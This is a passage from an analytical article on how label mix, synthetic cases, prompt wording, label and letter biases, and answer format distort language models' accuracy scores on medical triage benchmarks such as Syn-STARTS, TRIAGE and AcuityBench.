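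The published averages and standard deviations are enough to run a two-sample t-test, which doesn't need paired data. Because these figures are rounded, the test gives only approximate p-values, about 0.003 for GPT-3.5 and 0.02 for GPT-4. As before, the evidence is strong for GPT-3.5 and suggestive for GPT-4.

Arithmetic guarantees that some change of mix will move the score of any model with unequal recalls. The experiment measured the size of this effect in real models, whose scores moved by between zero and seven points when the mix changed from that of a typical training set to equal shares.

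Claude Opus 4 dates from 2025 and the other five models from 2024 or earlier, so the table doesn't show which current system to choose. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2025) is a peer-reviewed account of *TRIAGE*, but it deals with the effect of ethical and adversarial prompts. Still, there is little reason to think the problem has gone away. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash put 78% of the most urgent cases one level too low on a five-level scale for hospital emergency departments.

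### The rules missing from the prompt

The sorting rules determined the label of every synthetic case. Llama had these rules when it wrote the cases, but the prompt for the six models under test describes the four categories only in general terms and does not mention START or any of its checks. A model therefore has to recognise that the question calls for START and remember the rules, or rely on its general medical judgment, which may give a different answer.

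Kirch and colleagues reproduce a reply from GPT-3.5 about a 13-year-old girl with a foreign body lodged in her buttock. Her circulation is good and her mind is clear, but she cannot walk, so the correct tag is yellow. GPT-3.5 noted that she could not walk but still chose "minor" because the injury was not life-threatening. It judged the severity of the injury instead of applying the rule about walking. The reply came from an adversarial version of the prompt that told the model to cut costs, but the same reasoning would also fit the ordinary description of "minor".

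In *ChatGPT's performance before and after teaching in mass casualty incident triage*, Gan, Uddin and colleagues (2023) tested how much the rules help. They gave GPT-3.5 fifteen cases (four green, four yellow, four red and three black), and it got four right. They then explained START and the medical abbreviations in the questions and asked about the same cases again, and it got twelve right. Before the explanation, it had described breathing rates of 24 and 26 as elevated, as a doctor might well do, but START's limit is 30.

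Accuracy rose from 27% to 80%, but the experiment was small. Gan and colleagues used the same fifteen questions both times, in a single chat, and ran each round only once. The rules also did not prevent every mistake. The model later gave the breathing rate of the patient taking 26 breaths a minute as above 30.

Prompt wording can affect accuracy even when every prompt has the same purpose. Five disaster physicians wrote the nine prompts that Franc and colleagues used, and GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 47% to 72% depending on the prompt. That 25-point range is several times larger than any effect of the tag mix in Syn-STARTS.

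The recalls behind the seven-point drop are therefore specific to GPT-3.5 with the one prompt Hagiwara and colleagues tested, which left out the START rules. Adding them might raise recall on the weak tags enough that the mix hardly mattered, or it might help most with the tags that were already strong and make the drop larger. An emergency service would presumably include the rules, and it would need to measure the recalls again with its own prompt.

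### The same mix with harder cases

The largest differences in the study come from a comparison between sets with the same tag mix. Hagiwara and colleagues also ran the six models on the 54 adult cases from *TRIAGE* itself, which people had written for training, and compared the results with those on the synthetic sets with that mix.

| Model | Human-written cases | Synthetic cases, same mix | Difference in points |
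|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 29% | 21% | −8 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 64% | 86% | +22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 58% | +1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 92% | +26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 85% | +28 |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 85% | +13 |

GPT-3.5 scored 28 points higher on the synthetic cases than on the human-written ones, four times the drop caused by changing the mix. Claude Opus 4 was unaffected by the mix but scored 26 points higher on the synthetic cases. With 54 human-written cases, chance would seldom move a score by more than about 13 points in either direction, so it could explain GPT-4's difference but not those of GPT-3.5, Claude Opus 4 or Mixtral.

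This is the spectrum effect again, with written cases instead of patients. Reweighting GPT-3.5's recalls on synthetic cases to the adult *TRIAGE* mix would predict an accuracy of about 85% on *TRIAGE*, which is 28 points too high.

The published examples suggest why the synthetic cases are easier. In one synthetic case, a 67-year-old woman is unresponsive and not breathing, and breathing does not resume after someone tries to open her airway. These details follow the START check step by step and leave black as the only possible category. A black case from *TRIAGE* describes a 42-year-old man on a stretcher who has stopped breathing without his ambulance crew noticing. He has only the faint pulse of a dying person. The description leaves out whether anyone has opened his airway, a step START uses to separate red from black.

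The green cases show the same contrast. In a synthetic one, the patient has minor scratches and "is walking around", which is enough for a green tag at the first check. *TRIAGE* describes a drunk 21-year-old man with a deformed arm who is shouting that it hurts, and the reader has to guess that he can walk.

The generation process probably favours easy cases. Its prompt requires enough information to determine the tag, and its checks reject descriptions that do not match the findings, so a case that leaves something to infer is less likely to be included. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that strict checking restricts how a case can express its findings. The generated descriptions average 25 words and those in *TRIAGE* average 24, but a set of 54 generated descriptions uses only 187 different words on average, compared with 310 for the human-written cases.

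Some of the *TRIAGE* labels may also be debatable. When two specialists independently applied START to the 391 cases in the study by Franc and colleagues, they agreed on only 88% of them, and a third specialist settled the rest. If a description leaves out a finding, a model can give a sensible answer and still be marked wrong. Memorisation is a less likely explanation. *TRIAGE* drew on public training materials, so models that had seen those materials during training should have done better on the human-written cases, but most did worse.

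Hagiwara and colleagues nevertheless call the synthetic sets a trustworthy proxy for human-written ones. Besides the doctors' judgments, they cite a correlation of 0.92 between the models' scores on the two kinds of cases. A correlation measures whether models that do well on one set also tend to do well on the other, and it would still be 0.92 if every synthetic score were 20 points higher. The result also depends heavily on Mistral-7B, which did very badly on both sets. Among the other five models, the correlation is only 0.55.

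The order of the models changes too. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 tie at 57% on the human-written cases, but GPT-3.5 leads by 27 points on the synthetic ones. Claude Opus 4 trails GPT-4 by about three patients out of 54 on the human-written cases but leads it by seven points on the synthetic ones. The difference between a model's two scores ranges from −8 to +28 points, so an evaluator cannot convert one score into the other by subtracting a fixed amount.

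The results from Franc and colleagues suggest that the synthetic cases are the unusual ones. GPT-4's accuracy on their human-written cases, reweighted to the adult *TRIAGE* mix, is 70%, close to its 72% on *TRIAGE* and well below its 85% on Syn-STARTS. The prompts and the version of GPT-4 differed, so the match may be partly luck. A newer study of hospital triage, *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), uses both kinds of cases, with one collection that a language model generated from real emergency records and another that clinicians wrote.

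## Why language models err more on some labels than on others

In the test by Franc and colleagues, GPT-4 had much higher recall on red cases than on yellow ones. Yellow cases may be harder to recognise, but a gap like this can also come from the test itself, such as the words it uses as labels, the order in which it lists the options, or mistakes in its answer key. Some of these gaps shrink after a small change to the test, and the accuracy score then depends less on the label mix.

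### The pull of the label words

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. In many tests, the scoring program compares the probabilities of the label words and takes the highest as the model's answer. Those probabilities depend on the preceding text and on how common each word is in general. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) gives the example of a review-sorting task with the labels "good" and "atrocious". "Good" appears far more often in training data, so it starts with a higher probability. This makes no difference to a clear-cut review but can decide a lukewarm one, which raises recall on "good" and lowers it on "atrocious".

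Researchers measure this advantage by replacing the review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would then give both labels the same probability. Contextual calibration, a method from 2021, divides each label's probability for the review by its probability for the content-free input. Suppose a model gives a review 60% for "positive" and 40% for "negative", but gives "N/A" 75% and 25%. Dividing gives 0.8 and 1.6, which rescale to 33% and 67%, so the answer changes to "negative". Saerens and colleagues used the same arithmetic to adjust their network to a new label mix.

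Inputs that are really free of content are hard to find. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found that calibrating with "N/A" made GPT-J, an early open model, lean towards "positive" on sentiment tasks. The bias also depends on the subject of the test. Given random English words, GPT-J had no preference between "hate" and "neutral", but given random words from a set of tweets used to test hate-speech detection, it put 95% on "hate". They suggest that a model sorting medical descriptions into "sick" and "healthy" would lean towards "sick", because such descriptions are mostly of ill people. They therefore calibrated with random words from the test set.

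Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measured how common the problem was across ten models and 279 tasks. They divided the standard deviation of a model's per-class recalls by its accuracy. For the Llama 2 models, the result was around 0.4 even with eight worked examples in the prompt. On a task with two equally common labels and an accuracy of 60%, that would mean recalls of 84% and 36%. Contextual calibration made the imbalance worse in models trained to follow instructions. Training a model briefly on 16 examples reduced the imbalance, but its recalls remained far apart. These figures are a poor guide to current systems, because the models are now old, they had 7 to 40 billion parameters, and the larger ones already had more even recalls.

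Long labels are also at a disadvantage, because the probability of a label with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, and each extra token makes it smaller. When Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense used Llama 3.1 8B to sort texts by topic, it predicted short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. The usual fix is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but this favours labels with predictable endings, such as "Business & Finance", where "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &" whatever the text is about.

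Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore divided the geometric mean by the model's baseline probability for the label on content-free inputs. They scored the results by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages over the labels. The correction raised Llama's average over eight datasets from 54.2 to 63.5 points. It lowered the score on two datasets with few labels, by about six points on the one with four labels and about four points on the one with five. The prompts for those two datasets already included worked examples of every label, so there was less bias to remove.

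The choice of label words can be enough to make a model give every input the same label. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested two models that write from left to right and three diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several passes. In one experiment, they changed only the pair of label words for a set of film-review sentences. With "strong" for positive reviews and "weak" for negative ones, Qwen3.5 9B labeled 48% of the sentences "strong", about right for a balanced set. With "kind" and "cruel", it labeled every sentence "kind", so its recall was 100% on positive reviews and 0% on negative ones. Its accuracy was 50%, but if 90% of the reviews had been positive, the same answers would have scored 90%.

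Guo and Yuan then tried to repair 45 cases of collapse across the five models. Contextual calibration repaired 16. Batch calibration, which subtracts the average log-odds over the whole test batch, restored the balance between labels in all 45 and accuracy in 36. It could not restore accuracy in the other nine because the model's probabilities contained no usable information about the sentence.

Batch calibration subtracts the batch's average log-odds, which reflect the label mix as well as the model's bias. In a batch where 90% of reviews were positive, this would change some correctly labelled positive reviews to "negative". The method is therefore safest when the evaluator already knows that the labels are balanced, but labels for real patients seldom are.

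For triage, an evaluator could replace "deceased" with "black" or "category 4" and rerun the same cases. If recall changed, the word itself would be contributing to the errors.

### Moving the correct answers to one letter

In a multiple-choice test, the labels are the option letters. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used MMLU, a test with four-option questions on 57 subjects. They moved every correct answer to A, then to B, C and D in turn. This changed only the label mix and kept the questions and options the same.

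| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

Each of the last four columns gives the model's recall on one letter. GPT-3.5 scores 14 points higher than LLaMA in the original order, but three points lower when every correct answer is A. When every correct answer is D, GPT-3.5 scores eight points lower than Falcon. These are real examples of the reversal between the invented models P and Q.

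Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the letter or the position was responsible. When they removed the letters and had GPT-3.5 write out its chosen option, the standard deviation of its recalls fell from 5.5 points to 1.0. Shuffling the letters, so that B might come first, left it at 5.1. GPT-3.5's uneven recall therefore came mostly from a preference for certain letters, much like the preference for certain label words. Some other models still favoured certain positions even without letters.

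Newer models do better, though not uniformly. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with recent models and translated questions. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst letter when the model runs without extended reasoning.

| Model | English, direct answer | English, "step by step" | Chinese, "step by step" |
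|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which barely helped GPT-3.5 in 2023, now reduces most of the gaps in English. Li and colleagues' conclusion that scale and reasoning largely solve the problem is too strong for GPT-5.2, whose gap in Chinese is larger than that of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their claim that models with extended reasoning are "nearly immune" is based on tests of only two such models on these questions, both from DeepSeek, and one of those had little bias to begin with.

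Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, offer a clue to why more accurate models are less affected. They gave 41 versions of open-weight models (models anyone can download) the questions from 12 benchmarks, rotating the options so that each appeared once at every letter. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes between rotations. It limits how far accuracy can move when all the correct answers are placed at one letter, because a question that never flips is either always right or always wrong. More accurate models had much lower flip rates (a rank correlation of −0.95), and flips were most common when the two leading options had similar probabilities. A slight preference for a letter can change the answer only when those probabilities are close, which happens less often in more accurate models.

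Ok and colleagues also compared two remedies. The first, from Zheng and colleagues, estimates the model's preference for each letter on a few questions and divides it out of the probabilities on the rest. The second asks each question in one order and in reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities for each option. Both roughly halved the gap in accuracy between letters, but evening out accuracy does not always improve it. The first left almost as many questions flipping as before, while the second removed about a third of the flips, partly by making the model settle on the same wrong option. Both remedies need the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

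A simpler precaution is to spread the correct answers evenly over the letters. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answers through all four positions on a test for teachers and found that some models avoided D. The original test was roughly balanced, and its scores were very close to the averages of the four runs. Tests written by language models may be less balanced. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that nearly all the models it examined put the correct answer at D too rarely. A model that avoids D would score higher on such a test than on a balanced one.

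### Caution and its absence

In *TRIAGE*, Kirch and colleagues found that the four proprietary models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, gave patients too much care more often than too little. The two open-weight models, Mistral and Mixtral, did the opposite. They think safety training is the likely reason for the proprietary models' excess care. Companies train their models to avoid causing harm, which might lead a model to treat a doubtful case as serious.

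This is a plausible hypothesis, but they did not test it. A proper test would compare two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. They compared models from two American companies and one French one, and those models differ in many other ways.

The label mix also affects the direction of errors. A wrong tag can only give a green patient too much care or a red patient too little. A model that chose tags at random for the 87 cases would give too little care about 34 times and too much about 32 times, because red is the largest group. Mistral did not consistently beat random guessing, so its errors are weak evidence that it lacked caution. If most of the patients had been green, random guessing would have looked overcautious.

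A model can also recognise an emergency and still not recommend urgent care. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated these two steps. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. By comparing the two, they could work out the probability at which the model started sending people to hospital. Someone who wants to minimise harm should refer a patient when

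probability of an emergency > cost of a needless referral / (cost of a needless referral + cost of a missed emergency)

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold for referring a patient is a 1/11 (about 9%) probability of an emergency. Lowering the threshold raises recall on emergencies but reduces it on non-emergencies.

The main test had 64 emergencies and 512 other cases. All the models gave a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time, but their recommendations differed much more. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, had caught only 48% of the emergencies in an earlier study and needlessly referred about 10% of the other patients. The other models caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and needlessly referred 12% to 28% of the other patients.

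ChatGPT Health misses half of the emergencies, yet its accuracy on this mix works out at about 85%. A model that caught every emergency but needlessly referred 28% of the other cases would score only 75%, because emergencies make up just a ninth of the cases.

A better prompt can narrow this gap. Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral. The share of emergencies it handled correctly rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. A lower threshold alone would normally raise both, so the threshold cannot be the whole explanation. Yamin and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health may not have applied a single consistent trade-off.

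Other models varied in how closely they followed such instructions. GPT-5.4 followed them well even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 adjusted in the right direction but not enough, and DeepSeek's models hardly adjusted with reasoning switched off.

Without instructions, the models' thresholds, including those of DeepSeek's open-weight models, ranged from moderately to strongly cautious. Proprietary models also differ from one another. In *AcuityBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro under-triaged least but over-triaged a lot, while GPT-5-mini over-triaged least but missed more of the urgent cases. Whether a model is proprietary therefore seems to predict its caution poorly.

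### Unclear boundaries and wrong labels

Some labels are hard because their boundaries are not clearly defined. In triage, yellow borders green on one side and red on the other, and a prompt that omits the START rules leaves both boundaries vague. A model needs the rule that separates two neighbouring labels, and more explanation does not necessarily help. Kirch and colleagues tried describing the categories by the action each calls for or by its consequences for the patient, but the neutral descriptions from the training materials worked best.

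Even experts disagree when the categories are too fine. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, studied a task in which a model picks the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. Three lexicographers reviewed the difficult items, and their agreement was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Merging closely related senses raised both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy. A top model was significantly worse than the experts on the fine senses, but the difference mostly disappeared on the merged ones. Merging makes sense for dictionary entries that few readers can tell apart, but it would be a bad way to improve a triage score, because yellow and red patients need different treatment.

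The benchmark's own labels can also be wrong, and this lowers apparent recall most on rare labels. Changing the model's calibration or prompt can't fix these errors. Suppose a test has 900 green cases and 100 red ones, and its makers mislabel 5% of each. The red label then covers 95 red cases and 45 green ones, so a perfect model would have an apparent recall of 68% on red and 99% on green.

Real error rates can be higher than 5%. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) examined samples from four datasets that test whether a text is consistent with its source, and found that between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong. With corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, and it moved from third to first among nine models. DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on the same datasets, fell from second to eighth, presumably because it had learned some of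 the annotators' mistakes.

The language models' corrected scores may be slightly too high. Nahum and colleagues had experts recheck a label only when it differed from the combined prediction of several language models. If the models made the same mistake as the original annotator, the wrong label stayed in the answer key, and answers that matched it counted as correct.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for wrong labels in seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. Land traces the errors to mechanical labelling rules, mistakes copied from older datasets, and questions with no single defensible answer. One model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, which suggests that its training data included the test or that its developers had tuned it too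 closely to the benchmark.

Wrong labels matter more as models improve. After Philippov and colleagues changed 211 labels and removed 56 unanswerable items, the best models scored about 95%, and the differences between the top three model families were too small to distinguish from chance. At that level, a few dozen bad labels can change which model ranks first or make a model look weak on one category. Before attributing a low category score to the model, an evaluator should reread the items marked wrong in that category and a sample of those marked right.

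## What 2026 models get wrong at each level of urgency

The Syn-STARTS prompt about a bombed stadium is unlike what a worried person types into a chatbot. *AcuityBench*, from May 2026, tests newer models on a more ordinary question, how soon someone needs care. The four possible answers are home (monitor the problem at home), routine (see a doctor within weeks), urgent (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) and emergency (go to the emergency department now).

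The cases come from five public collections. HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI, supplied 369, all from its theme on emergency referrals. Another 362 are posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The rest are 78 vignettes (short case descriptions) from a study of ChatGPT Health, 45 vignettes from a test of symptom checkers, and 60 synthetic messages from patients to their doctors. For 247 of the 914 cases, the original labels matched the four urgency levels. Twenty emergency physicians labelled the others, with five physicians labelling each case. They could name two neighbouring levels if both seemed reasonable.

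Only 527 of the 914 cases count towards the accuracy score. The physicians disagreed too much about 217 of the others, and 170 have two acceptable levels. Of the 527 clear cases, 77 are home, 110 routine, 78 urgent and 262 emergency. Emergencies make up 50% of the clear cases but only 31% of all 914, not counting cases on the border between urgent and emergency. Leaving out the disputed cases makes the answer key more reliable, but it also changes the label mix.

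Each of twelve models chose an urgency level for every case five times, and its most frequent choice counted as its answer. Accuracy ranged from 53.3% for Llama 3.3 70B to 85.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Equal scores, opposite errors

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini came second and third. Multiplying their published rates by 527 gives the following counts.

| Result on 527 clear cases | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
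|---|---|---|
| Correct | 418 (79.3%) | 411 (78.0%) |
| Over-triaged | 96 (18.2%) | 29 (5.5%) |
| Under-triaged | 13 (2.5%) | 87 (16.5%) |

The two models were only seven correct answers apart, but GPT-5-mini under-triaged almost seven times as many people. Gemini recognised 260 of the 262 emergencies but chose the right level for only 158 of the other 265 cases, or 60%. GPT-5-mini was much better at recognising when someone could stay at home, with an error rate of 13% on those cases. Gemini would be safer for a person having a heart attack, but it would send more people with minor complaints to a doctor.

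*AcuityBench* cites a 2026 preprint, *Aggregate benchmark scores obscure patient safety implications of errors across frontier language models* (Linzmayer, Ramaswamy and colleagues), for the general point that overall accuracy obscures clinically different kinds of failure.

### High recall from overusing one label

Recall at a single level can also mislead. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B made almost no errors on urgent cases because they labeled so many cases urgent, yet they had the two lowest accuracies of the twelve models. A program that labeled every case urgent would have 100% recall on urgent cases and 15% accuracy overall.

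Llama over-triaged about 165 cases, nearly all among the 187 home and routine ones. If it labeled every case it got wrong as urgent, it used that label 324 times and was right 78 times, a precision of 24%. The true precision may be somewhat higher, because Llama may have assigned some of those cases to other levels.

*AcuityBench* also says that both models labelled the large majority of emergencies "urgent" rather than "emergency", but its error rates rule this out. Llama under-triaged 81 (15.4%) of the clear cases. Even if all 81 were emergencies, Llama still recognised 181 of the 262 emergencies (69%). The same calculation gives at least 66% for Qwen.

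Accepting either of two levels as correct can hide a model's tendency to answer "urgent". Llama scored 100% on the cases where the physicians considered both urgent and emergency reasonable, and 96% on those between routine and urgent. A model that always answered "urgent" would score 100% on both groups. On the cases between home and routine, where "urgent" is wrong, Llama scored 13%.

### Dropping one source at a time

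Gemini and GPT-5-mini did well on different collections.

| Source | Clear cases | Share that are emergencies | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 250 | 75% | 90.4% | 79.2% |
| Reddit posts | 180 | 23% | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| ChatGPT Health vignettes | 44 | 27% | 75.0% | 84.1% |
| Symptom-checker vignettes | 34 | 50% | 70.6% | 67.6% |
| Synthetic patient messages | 19 | 16% | 63.2% | 63.2% |

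The near tie between GPT-5-mini and Gemini depends on how many cases each collection supplied. Without HealthBench, GPT-5-mini would lead by 76.9% to 69.3%. Without the Reddit posts, Gemini would lead by 85.0% to 77.8%. The ranking reverses as it did for the invented models P and Q, but here the mix of sources changes instead of the mix of labels.

*AcuityBench* tests how much such choices matter by re-ranking the twelve models after dropping each source in turn, and separately by balanced accuracy, which gives each level of urgency equal weight. It compares each new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of models that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.82 means that six pairs swapped.

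| Change | Kendall's tau | Pairs that swap | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop HealthBench | 0.85 | 5 | 3 places |
| Drop Reddit posts | 0.76 | 8 | 5 places |
| Drop any one of the other three | 0.97 | 1 | 1 place |
| Weight the four levels equally | 0.82 | 6 | 3 places |

The ranking is broadly stable, as the benchmark paper concludes, but less so in the middle than at the extremes. Claude Opus 4.7 came first and Llama last every time, while GPT-5-mini falls from third place to eighth without the Reddit posts. The drop looks dramatic because the scores are so close, with only about three points then separating third place from eighth. So the benchmark supports the claim that Claude Opus 4.7 is better at this task than Llama, but not that GPT-5-mini is better than GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5-mini scores 0.8 points higher on the full set.

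The test also doesn't cover mixes with few emergencies. Even with equal weights, a quarter of the cases are emergencies, and they probably make up a far smaller share of the cases sent to a chatbot for the general public. The ranking could change more with such a mix. Only the equal weighting isolates the effect of the label mix, because dropping a source also changes the kind of case within each label.

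Absolute scores changed more than ranks. The largest change from dropping one source was 13.5 points, when Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 63.0% to 49.5% without HealthBench. Equal weighting lowered every model's accuracy because it halved the weight of emergencies, which most models recognise best.

If only 5% of a chatbot's users had an emergency and the other levels kept their relative sizes, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have an accuracy of about 62% instead of 79%, with the same recall at each level. A company that advertised "79% accurate medical advice" would be describing accuracy on the benchmark's mixture of cases. *AcuityBench* warns that its pooled accuracy does not describe a population of real users.

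Other test makers also include many serious cases because they want to see how models handle them. In Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, which tests whether models flag patients who need prompt attention, 640 of the 900 synthetic patients are serious cases. A model that flagged every patient would be correct for about 71% of them.

### Free conversation lowers the urgency

A person who asks a chatbot for advice gets a written reply rather than one of four urgency levels, so *AcuityBench* ran the same cases again and let the models answer freely. GPT-4.1 then classified each reply by the level it conveyed. On a sample of 132 replies, it agreed with one human reader 75% of the time and with another 84%. The two readers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

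When a model's free reply conveyed a different level of urgency from the one it had chosen before, the reply was less urgent 91% of the time. The averages across the twelve models show that an accuracy score would reveal little of this.

| Average of twelve models | Choosing a level | Free reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70.6% | 71.5% |
| Over-triaged | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Under-triaged | 11.5% | 23.8% |

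Accuracy rose by one point while the share of people under-triaged doubled. In emergencies, the models often began with a mild suggestion, such as calling a doctor or visiting an urgent care clinic, and only later listed the signs that should send someone to the emergency department. Giving the mild advice first suits a minor complaint. Free replies were therefore more accurate on home and routine cases and less accurate on urgent and emergency ones. A different label mix could have made either format look better.

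Individual models' scores changed a good deal. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 85% to about 72%, and from first place to sixth, as its under-triage rose from 7% to about 25%. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 71% to 78% and took first place. These figures depend on how GPT-4.1 weighted the parts of a reply. Its grading was based on the main recommendation, but a frightened patient might read on to the warning signs and act on those.

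A shorter reply may leave less room for this softening. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) asked chatbots for one sentence on what to do next and when. The chatbots recognised 96% of emergencies in this format, compared with 94% when they had to choose an urgency level.

### How ChatGPT Health missed half of the emergencies

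OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it that month, using the four urgency levels that *AcuityBench* later adopted. The test used 30 scenarios written by clinicians. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. Each version had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and gender and sometimes added an obstacle to getting care or a remark that might sway the model's judgement. Half of the resulting 960 prompts had a single correct level.

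| Level | Scenarios | Replies | Correct | Over-triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
| Routine | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| Urgent | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| Emergency | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy was 66.2%, which is not close to its accuracy at any of the four levels of urgency. It did best in the middle of the scale and worst at both ends.

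Public attention focused on the finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, a figure that comes from just two scenarios. One was a worsening asthma attack, which it under-triaged in 28 of 32 replies, often noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, which it under-triaged in 5 of 32. Because the 64 replies repeat the same two scenarios, they are weak evidence of how it would handle other kinds of emergency.

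Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on four classic emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It got all 128 of those prompts right. Including them lowers the share of emergencies it missed from 52% to 17% and raises its overall accuracy from 66% to 73%. Reweighting by label can't determine which figures to use, because the classic emergencies have the same label as the others. An evaluator has to estimate how many emergencies in real use resemble the asthma attack and how many resemble the stroke.

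Accuracy on home cases varied just as much. ChatGPT Health chose the right level for 66% of them when the prompt included test results and other findings, but for only 5% when it included just symptoms and history.

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a service for doctors that retrieves medical sources before it answers. It under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies and over-triaged 68% of home cases. Its accuracy was 71.3%, five points above ChatGPT Health's, but that figure excludes 31 clear cases in which it declined to give a level. Counting those as wrong gives about 320 correct answers out of 480, compared with 318 for ChatGPT Health. The two services were about equally accurate, although ChatGPT Health missed 33 emergencies and OpenEvidence missed eight.

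### Was the answer format to blame?

*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026), a reply to the ChatGPT Health study, argues that the study's prompts resembled an exam. Unlike the messages people usually send a chatbot, the prompts required the model to answer with one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

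To test the effect of the letters, five other models responded to an asthma emergency 25 times by picking a letter and 25 times in their own words. When picking a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In their own words, all three recommended it every time. The other two, both Claude models, recommended it every time in both formats.

This is the opposite of the pattern in *AcuityBench*, where free replies were less urgent. The asthma result comes from a single case, chosen because it had caused most of the emergency errors. Across all 17 scenarios, accuracy was 70.1% for patient-style messages with free replies and 63.6% in the exam format. Two language models, one of them Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the scenarios under a researcher's direction. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both among the models tested, then scored the free replies in place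 of doctors.

Another of their tests weakens the claim in the title. They gave other models all 16 variants of the original study's prompt for the asthma scenario without test results, and still required a letter as the answer. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care 16 times and Claude Opus 4.6 seven times, while ChatGPT Health had chosen it once in the original study. All three faced the same format, so the format alone cannot explain why ChatGPT Health did so much worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region. They do show that requiring a letter can change the advice a model gives, which is a good reason not to read 52% as the rate at which real users with an emergency get bad advice.

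### The weak level differs between tests

The pattern was different for psychiatric cases. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 112 synthetic patients, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. The levels resemble those above, except that the second means seeing a doctor within a week. The table compares the chatbots' average recalls with those of ChatGPT Health.

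| Level | 15 chatbots, psychiatric cases | ChatGPT Health, mostly physical illness |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest urgency | 46.2% | 35.2% |
| Second | 19.6% | 93.0% |
| Third | 52.4% | 76.9% |
| Emergency | 94.4% | 48.4% |

Of the chatbots' 786 errors, 763 were over-triage. Four of the chatbots got none of the 28 cases at the second level right.

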